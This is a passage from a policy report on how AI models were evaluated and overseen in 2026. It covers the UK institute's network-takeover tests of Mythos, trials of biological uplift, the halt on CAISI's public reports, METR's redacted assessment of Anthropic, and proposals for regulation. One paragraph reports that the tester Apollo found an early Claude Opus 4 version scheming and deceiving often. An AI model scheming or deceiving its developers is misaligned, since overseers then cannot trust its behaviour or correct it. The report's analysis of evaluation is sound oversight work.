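The institute first tested Mythos on exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over this network requires 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's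 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment. Neither network had defenders watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected company networks once somebody had given it access, but the institute could not say whether Mythos would beat a good defence.

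Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought these results backed up Anthropic's claims, while the journalist Tom Quinn wrote that the question was still open. They were partly judging different claims. The tests clearly support the claim that Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models. They don't show whether it could break into a well-defended bank. They also don't measure how many unknown flaws it could find in real software, because the institute used practice systems that it had built to be vulnerable.

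Later tests weakened the sceptics' case. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos, which the institute tested in May, took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before.

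The institute, a government body with no model to sell, had itself underestimated how fast hacking ability was growing, while critics accused a company of hype. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

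The announcement also had mixed consequences for Anthropic. It brought the company enormous attention, but the export controls in June applied to Anthropic's own models, so if the company had hoped to burden its rivals with rules, it was the first to be restricted.

### Reassurances about later models

Most of the evidence that companies understate danger comes from their reassurances. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it again judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. But it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

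Its next model, Mythos 5.1, received the same verdict. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis on LessWrong, agrees with the verdict based on the public evidence but finds that evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, and only three of them assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that the human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so a model with a larger computing budget might have done better.

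When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from a misbehaving model from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures of incidents during hacking tests. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for a different risk, automated research.

If companies understate the dangers, their risk ratings should later need upward correction, as Anthropic's did. But Anthropic published the correction in a document that accompanied a product launch, which is odd for a company determined to hide the risk. Overconfidence is a simpler explanation, though it would be just as dangerous if officials relied on the rating.

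### Why the findings differ

In each of the trials below, some people had AI and others had only the internet.

| Biology trial | Who paid for it or ran it | Participants | Task | Difference AI made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, published 2024 | RAND | 12 teams of three | Written plan | None clear |
| OpenAI, published 2024 | OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | Small, not significant |
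| Anthropic pilot, 2024 | Anthropic | 8 people | Basic laboratory work | None |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan | Large |
| Active Site, 2025 | Developers' association and two non-profits | 153 novices | Harder laboratory work | None clear in finishing |
| Computer-based study, 2026 | Scale AI helped to run it | Novices | Questions and code | Large |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | 18 biologists with doctorates | Written method | Clear, but short of the company's mark |

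The results vary more with the type of task than with who funded the study. Neither laboratory trial found a clear benefit, although Anthropic funded one and helped fund the other. All the large or clear gains came from work on paper or at a computer. A written plan is only a stand-in for the real task, and it doesn't test manual skill and judgement, which is where most of the novices in Massachusetts failed. Tests on undefended practice networks also differ from real attacks, though probably by less, because hacking is done on computers anyway.

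Part of the disagreement also comes from the age of the models. RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023, and Anthropic's planning trial used one from 2025, so all three could be right. For the same reason, the laboratory result from summer 2025 is no longer a reliable guide to what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

Versions of the same model can differ too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the testing firm Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often, and complained that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version. Anthropic may well have fixed the problem, but without a second test by Apollo, there was no before-and-after comparison by the same outside tester.

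Safeguards also explain some of the differences. RAND's volunteers struggled with refusals, while Anthropic's used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed.

The effect of participants' skill is harder to isolate. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, but only the experts had the version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, another forum post, argues that novices are the wrong people to study because AI will make experts dangerous first. If so, the largest laboratory trial tested the less worrying group, while Anthropic tested experts but only on written answers.

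Changing a threshold late can also alter a verdict. After the laboratory work had ended, Active Site lowered the bar for one task to a fifth of its original level because it had given participants too little material to reach the original. It made the change before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so deliberate bias is unlikely. Anthropic's position is more awkward because it was interpreting its own rule when it already had a finished model to assess. While judging Mythos Preview, it wrote that one reading of its policy did not match the risks it had meant the policy to cover, and that it would probably revise the policy. That clarification may be correct.

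### Who paid, and who had the model

Funding probably had little to do with the difference between the results of laboratory and paper tests, or between those for 2023 and 2025 models, but it may have influenced which tasks people tested. A planning exercise takes days and can be done after a model is finished and before it launches, whereas the Massachusetts trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months later. A company in a hurry will tend to choose the quicker test, whether that test overstates or understates the danger.

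Control of the model sometimes matters more than money. OpenAI could give its own volunteers a version that answered everything. RAND had to use what the companies provided, and the models' refusals may have made AI look less dangerous than it was. An independent test can therefore understate the danger simply because the tester has a more restricted version of the model.

These comparisons do not show that companies generally overstate or understate the dangers. In hacking, the British tests confirmed much of what Anthropic had claimed but did not settle the rest. In biology, warnings based on written tests implied that novices could do more in a laboratory than they actually could, but Anthropic had said in its main warning only that it could not rule the danger out. The argument that companies understate the dangers is based on the weak evidence behind their reassuring conclusions. Outside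 testers have not found a developer reporting much less hacking or biological ability than the testers measured.

Very few comparisons exist, though, and most of them concern Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey listed no human uplift trial for the current models of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Anthropic can be accused of both overstating and understating the dangers partly because it publishes results that people can argue about. When a developer runs no trials, or keeps them private, critics have nothing to compare and can't tell whether its models are dangerous.

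Outsiders also depend on companies to supply the models. The British institute could test Mythos before the public had it because Anthropic agreed, and the biosecurity group SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gave outside testers a nearly finished version of Mythos 5.1 to study some risks, but it has not disclosed any such assessment for biological and chemical weapons.

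## Who controls what the public learns?

In 2026 the US government's testing centre stopped reporting on individual AI models. That year one developer, Anthropic, let outside evaluators see far more of its internal data than before but kept control of what they could publish.

### The end of CAISI's public reports

On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed his order on AI security, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The article, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo summarised it in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials wanted a pause while the government put the order into effect, and they worried that models such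 as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

The pause has continued even though at least part of the original reason for it is gone. The White House finished the order's voluntary framework in early August, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too broad, because CAISSI released draft advice on measuring uplift the same month. It has stopped publishing how particular models performed.

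Fear of misuse explains only part of the decision. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek gave the rate at which the company's models obeyed malicious requests. Knowing that rate doesn't show anyone how to build a weapon, and anyone can download the models and test them. Rivalry within the government may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Nextgov/FCW's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* reported a sharp fall in morale in Cairncross's office, which people attributed partly to misgivings about how the office had handled AI and cybersecurity.

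There is little sign that AI companies asked for the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier, and American developers benefited when a government laboratory found their Chinese rivals less secure. But these developers also have less to fear from a tester that cannot publish its findings about them.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June, before the August date that the Associated Press gave for Congress's first questions. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he agreed that the NSA's expertise was needed and that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he asked the White House to let CAISI carry on and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away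 from unsafe Chinese models. Both evaluations he cited were of DeepSeek's models, the later one from 1 May 2026. So the halt also stopped reports that supported the administration's own campaign against Chinese AI.

### A small centre without a permanent head

The centre has had little of the stability that would help it resist pressure. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

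The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, compared with roughly $80 million for the British institute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent an amount equal to about 75% of the American budget on federal lobbying in a single quarter of 2026. A centre this small has to choose a few subjects and rely on other agencies, contractors and the developers for the rest.

If the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office, as two former officials told the Associated Press they had been asked to, the centre also answers to that office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry and politicise judgements about hacking and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

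The opposing hope is that closeness to the president will bring the centre prominence and money. This is plausible, since an office that the president's staff consult every week is harder to underfund or leave out of a decision, and a developer would hesitate to ignore its advice. But so far the centre has gained neither a permanent director nor a larger budget.

No one has reported the White House changing a finding, but the halt on publication has made such a change much harder to detect. If CAISI published its results, a researcher could test the same model after release and notice that the official verdict was too mild. Because the results are private and the reporting is informal, an official could ask for gentler wording in a phone call and leave no record.

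The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety. A US agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, so a manufacturer that disliked its result would have to dispute it in public. The comparison is limited because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might teach someone how to use them, a risk that crash-test data doesn't carry.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

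On 5 November 2026, the non-profit testing group METR published the most revealing outside study of a frontier developer, which examined the speed of AI research at Anthropic. That speed matters to anyone who tests for dangerous uses, because test results go out of date sooner when models improve faster. If models improve twice as fast, they make as much progress during a six-month test as they used to make in a year.

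Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment and signed the Accord in September. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company described METR's access as "employee-like" and said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR carried out its work at Anthropic. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

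Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks was probably about double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or three.

Outsiders can examine only one part of the evidence, a composite score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. A reader could defend almost any figure from 1.1 to 2.9 using the scores alone, and METR settled on two partly because of other things it had seen.

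METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Individual speedups may not raise the overall pace as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for the training run.

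Outsiders see only when models launch, so they can misjudge the trend in AI progress even if every published score is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once internal models are included. METR could place those models on the timeline because it knew when each had become available to most employees.

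### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

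Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check, but argued that they were commercially sensitive.

That reason deserves some weight, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing a guide to speeding it up would add to the danger. But a company with no interest in safety would also want to keep these details from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material Anthropic would have released if it had no competitors. In October 2025, METR judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report "justified on balance" (METR, 2025). This time it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be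 ideal.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. The two had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. This may matter more than some of the redactions, because the split would have been direct evidence of how much Anthropic invests in safety, and neither METR nor the public has it.

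METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Evaluators depend on this access for their next investigation, even if they take no money from the developer.

### A factor of two

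In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

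The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Based on the public text, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

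METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The August report had therefore understated the acceleration, though as far as METR could tell, it had not hidden an impending catastrophe. The public wording was consistent with the company's central estimate but left out the doubt around it. A reader who knew of that doubt would have expected the threshold to become relevant soon.

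In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This would have surprised readers of the August report, but not METR's staff, who had seen the private version.

### Secrecy and its costs

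The arguments for secrecy depend on what is being kept secret. As with the NSA's hacking benchmark, details of a working attack can help an attacker, and test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. Training methods can help a rival.

Secrecy can also be a condition of access. Anthropic gave METR data that no outsider had seen before, and it might have refused if METR had been free to publish all of it. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not exist otherwise. He also suggested that Congress demand the full version. Legislators could then check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors, although a committee with few technical staff might not understand what it read.

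But secrecy hides mistakes. In May 2026 METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, which had relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. If a government office made the same mistake in an unpublished test, there might be nobody outside to point it out.

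Favouritism is equally hard to see. In 2026 the administration fought Anthropic in court while the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI. Suppose CAISI tested one company's model for three weeks and the other's for three days, or described similar weaknesses as "serious" in one and "manageable" in the other. Each company would see only its own result, but a reader with both reports could quickly spot the difference.

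Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds three reasons for publishing the evidence and not only the verdict:

- Companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, since sharing details privately with a competitor is awkward and legally risky.
- Scientists outside the industry can join the argument. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from moving fast.
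- Outsiders can judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Her third reason is more persuasive because it exposes her own employer to criticism. She concedes that not everything can be published. When METR investigated the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Her wider complaint is that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so a confidential audit of those claims would establish very little.

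The British institute's report on Claude Mythos suggests that a useful compromise between openness and secrecy is possible. It disclosed how many attempts succeeded on the 32-step practice network and that no defenders were watching. A criminal could learn from it that Mythos was good at hacking, which Anthropic had already announced, but not how to carry out any of the steps.

### What could be published safely

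METR's assessment offers a practical guide, because METR had to sort its findings into those it could publish and those it could not.

| Information | What METR published about Anthropic | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Method in outline | Length of the visit, number of interviews, kinds of data, no use of unreleased models | Hardly anyone |
| Who took part | Size of the team, and the job offer to one member | Hardly anyone |
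| Funding | No payment, but free use of models | Nobody |
| Verdict | About twice the old rate, with a range | Rivals, slightly: they learn that such a pace is possible |
| Dissent | The team was not unanimous | Nobody |
| Detailed evidence | Some benchmark results; most of the rest redacted | Rivals, and in other tests attackers |

A government tester could publish the first five rows for nearly every model. In the invented hospital trial, readers would learn that only four of the 40 volunteers succeeded, and whether any assessor thought the trial was too small to support a pass. This would show readers how little evidence the verdict rests on without helping an attacker.

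Dissent is probably the most valuable of these and the easiest to lose. A verdict of "low risk" on its own looks the same whether all six assessors agreed or four outvoted two. The next tester can also use the minority's reasons to decide where to look.

There are a few exceptions. Naming weapons scientists might put them at risk, so a report could name only their laboratory. If a model has found flaws in hospital software, even the verdict might have to wait until the software's makers have fixed them. If testers found that a freely downloadable model gives real help with a particular poison, announcing it would tell poisoners which model to download. In such cases officials could delay publication and set a date for reviewing the delay, whereas CAISI's pause has no published end date.

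### What California and New York require

Two state laws limit a developer's freedom to keep quiet. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in President Biden's order, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to:

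- publish a safety framework, which explains among other things how they set thresholds and protect their model weights, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part;
- report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
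- send the emergency services office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

The public sees the framework and the model reports. The incident reports and the summaries about internal use go to officials, who are to publish anonymised accounts of incidents each year from 2027. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which gives the state a source of information the company doesn't control.

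New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade publication The Paypers, developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Registration has already opened. A similar Illinois law goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028.

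These duties are mandatory, unlike those in the Accord or the agreements with CAISSI. But the developer still writes the framework and sets its thresholds. Under California's law, it can also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its redactions of METR's assessment, so a law like California's would probably have allowed most of them.

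SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A prosecutor would have trouble using this ban against wording like "not yet by a factor of 2", because it matched the company's central estimate and left out only the company's doubts.

California's legislators made their own choice of hazards when they defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack on one hospital that harmed 20 patients would not qualify, and neither would most fraud and surveillance.

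Neither state can make a federal agency publish its findings. Californians may learn from a developer's report that government testers examined a new model, but the developer chooses how to describe the result, and CAISI no longer publishes its own account for comparison.

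## How could the work be shared without one side setting the agenda?

Under the American arrangements of 2026, a company can withhold an unreleased model from government testers, the NSA's director sets a secret threshold, and neither side has to publish what it finds. Reformers have proposed several other ways to divide the work. Four questions help to compare them: who picks the hazards, who pays the assessors, who can compel a company to give access, and who can publish the results. A scheme can do well on only some of these. For example, a publicly funded inspector with a legal right to examine any model may still have to look only for the dangers that a minister has chosen.

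### Research centres as a second opinion

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors under the June order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), these centres depend on federal support and have long-term relationships with their sponsoring agencies, which expect independent advice in return.

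The federation suggests four candidates: a security centre run by MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four have secure buildings and have worked on AI or cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme for checking cloud services. The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already hold government contracts.

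The centres could catch a bad benchmark, but they would be less independent of the government than of the companies. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint and pay the people checking the NSA's work. The NSA itself sponsors the research centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, according to the National Science Foundation's list of such centres. A laboratory that contradicts its sponsor risks losing its next contract, much like an auditor who contradicts a developer.

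A different sponsor would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department to measure and evaluate AI models. Such a centre could disagree with the NSA without offending its funder, though it would depend on the commerce secretary.

The federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria that define trusted partners by what they do. A rejected hospital could then cite a published rule, which it can't do now. Neither reform would let anyone demand a model from an unwilling developer, and the NSA's director would still choose which abilities to measure.

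### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can go wrong when a company's own staff do part of the government's checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to inspect every part of every new aircraft, so it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to approve some parts on its behalf. Before 2009 these employees reported to FAA engineers, but under the system Boeing adopted that year, Boeing picked them and they reported to its managers. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised the around 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

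The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The first version acted only in rare conditions at high speed. Boeing later made it much stronger and extended it to low speeds, but it still relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

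The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached different FAA officials in fragments, and that the agency could not properly judge the system as a whole. The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, found that key FAA staff had not known how powerful the software had become.

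The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session and did not tell the agency, apparently without breaking any rule. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with that authority said they had felt undue pressure.

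Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MCAS software look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch from the older 737. In 2016 a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the responsible officials agreed without knowing about the stronger version. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled those officials.

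The FAA had legal authority, agreed safety standards and the power to ground an aircraft, but it still missed the hazard because the company controlled the description of what had changed. AI testers also depend on developers to tell them what has changed, because a developer may alter a model after they have examined it. Requiring developers to report late changes that affect dangerous abilities would address this problem and take little effort compared with a longer test.

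The comparison has limits. An aircraft cannot carry passengers until the FAA certifies it, whereas no American agency has to approve an AI model, so AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had. Aviation also has decades of accident data and detailed standards for how often a part may fail, and nobody has an equivalent for a model that might help a poisoner. Investigators recovered the flight recorders from both crashes, but a criminal who uses an AI model on a private computer may leave no evidence of having used it.

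A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks for this work, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. The same two protections would suit AI evaluators who work inside a developer, such as the METR staff who spent the autumn at Anthropic.

### An industry body with a government supervisor

Vinh Nguyen expects the White House task force to let the six companies behind the Accord form a self-regulatory organisation. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he compares the organisation with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Jay Clayton, the task force's chairman, oversaw FINRA when he led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

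So that the six companies do not define safety by themselves, Nguyen would add a second class of members:

- banks and health-care companies that use frontier models;
- government AI laboratories;
- public-interest groups.

These members would advise on standards. If the companies ignored their advice, the members could complain publicly or appeal to a government overseer chosen by the task force. A national laboratory or a federally funded research centre would pass on the security agencies' priorities, and civil society groups would nominate an organisation to explain which harms worry them most. Allied bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute would also get a forum.

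FINRA is a private non-profit with more than 3,000 member firms. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for most of this work. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes after the public can comment on them. It can also rewrite FINRA's rules and hear appeals against FINRA's punishments. FINRA's board must have more members from outside the industry than from within it.

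That outside majority goes back to a scandal on the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied Nasdaq price records and found that the dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association had to give outsiders more power, separate its regulatory arm from its market and spend another $100 million on enforcement.

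AI differs from this episode in two ways. The economists needed nobody's permission because researchers could already get the prices, but most test results on unreleased AI models are not available to them. The SEC could also force the association to reform, whereas Nguyen's overseer would answer to a task force with no statutory authority, so it could publicise a complaint but probably not change a standard.

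Nguyen's outsiders would also have less power than FINRA's public directors, because they would advise rather than vote. This is more serious because the membership is small: six frontier developers could readily agree on an easy test, whereas FINRA's thousands of brokers have conflicting interests, and a rule that suits the largest will often annoy the rest. Giving outsiders seven votes to the companies' six would be a stronger safeguard than any right to complain.

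Even the full version of this system can fail. Bernard Madoff, who had held senior posts in the industry's self-regulatory bodies, ran an enormous fraud that neither FINRA nor the SEC stopped before it collapsed in 2008. His investors could at least count their losses, but when an AI model helps an attacker, the victims may be strangers who never dealt with the developer and may never learn that AI was involved.

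### Competition law when rivals write the rules

American competition law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies may write technical standards together, but they can also use a standard to keep a competitor out.

In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit. They and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, which may have been a real danger, but they also had a financial interest in the result. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the leading steel conduit maker could not escape liability by treating the vote as ordinary political lobbying.

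AI companies could face the same accusation. Suppose the Accord's signatories agreed that every frontier developer must monitor all use of its models. This would help catch criminals, but it would also rule out published models, which people run on their own computers. Some of the signatories' cheapest competitors publish their models.

An agreement to slow down carries a greater legal risk. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development. A company may slow down by itself, but a shared timetable would look more like a cartel, even if everyone involved sincerely feared an accident. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' society, which had banned competitive bidding because it feared cheap work would be dangerous. The court held that companies can't justify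 such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Government supervision can remove much of the antitrust risk. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a competition suit against investment banks, partly because the SEC actively supervised the conduct at issue. That protection rests on laws passed by Congress, so a voluntary AI body could not count on it. Until Congress acts, the companies could limit their meetings to test methods, incidents and security flaws, and not discuss prices or launch dates. They would also run less risk if CAISI wrote the standard after a public consultation, because the law generally protects companies that ask the government to adopt a rule.

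### Tests that a developer cannot refuse

On 29 September 2026, the day of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill on compulsory testing by unanimous consent. A single senator can stop this procedure, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, did so. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions:

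- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
- They would have to adopt safety plans.
- They would report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing number of state laws, and warned against acting hastily during a race with China. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would put safety before their value. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory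 testing the same day, so the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly.

Warner had earlier proposed a weaker requirement in his Secure AI Act. Developers would have to let the government examine covered models but would not need its approval to release them. The NSA's director would offer guidance, which companies could ignore. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licence. This arrangement would stop developers from keeping testers out and give a hostile administration less opportunity to punish a company than a licence would.

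Other senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, though Cruz said he was still working on a bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

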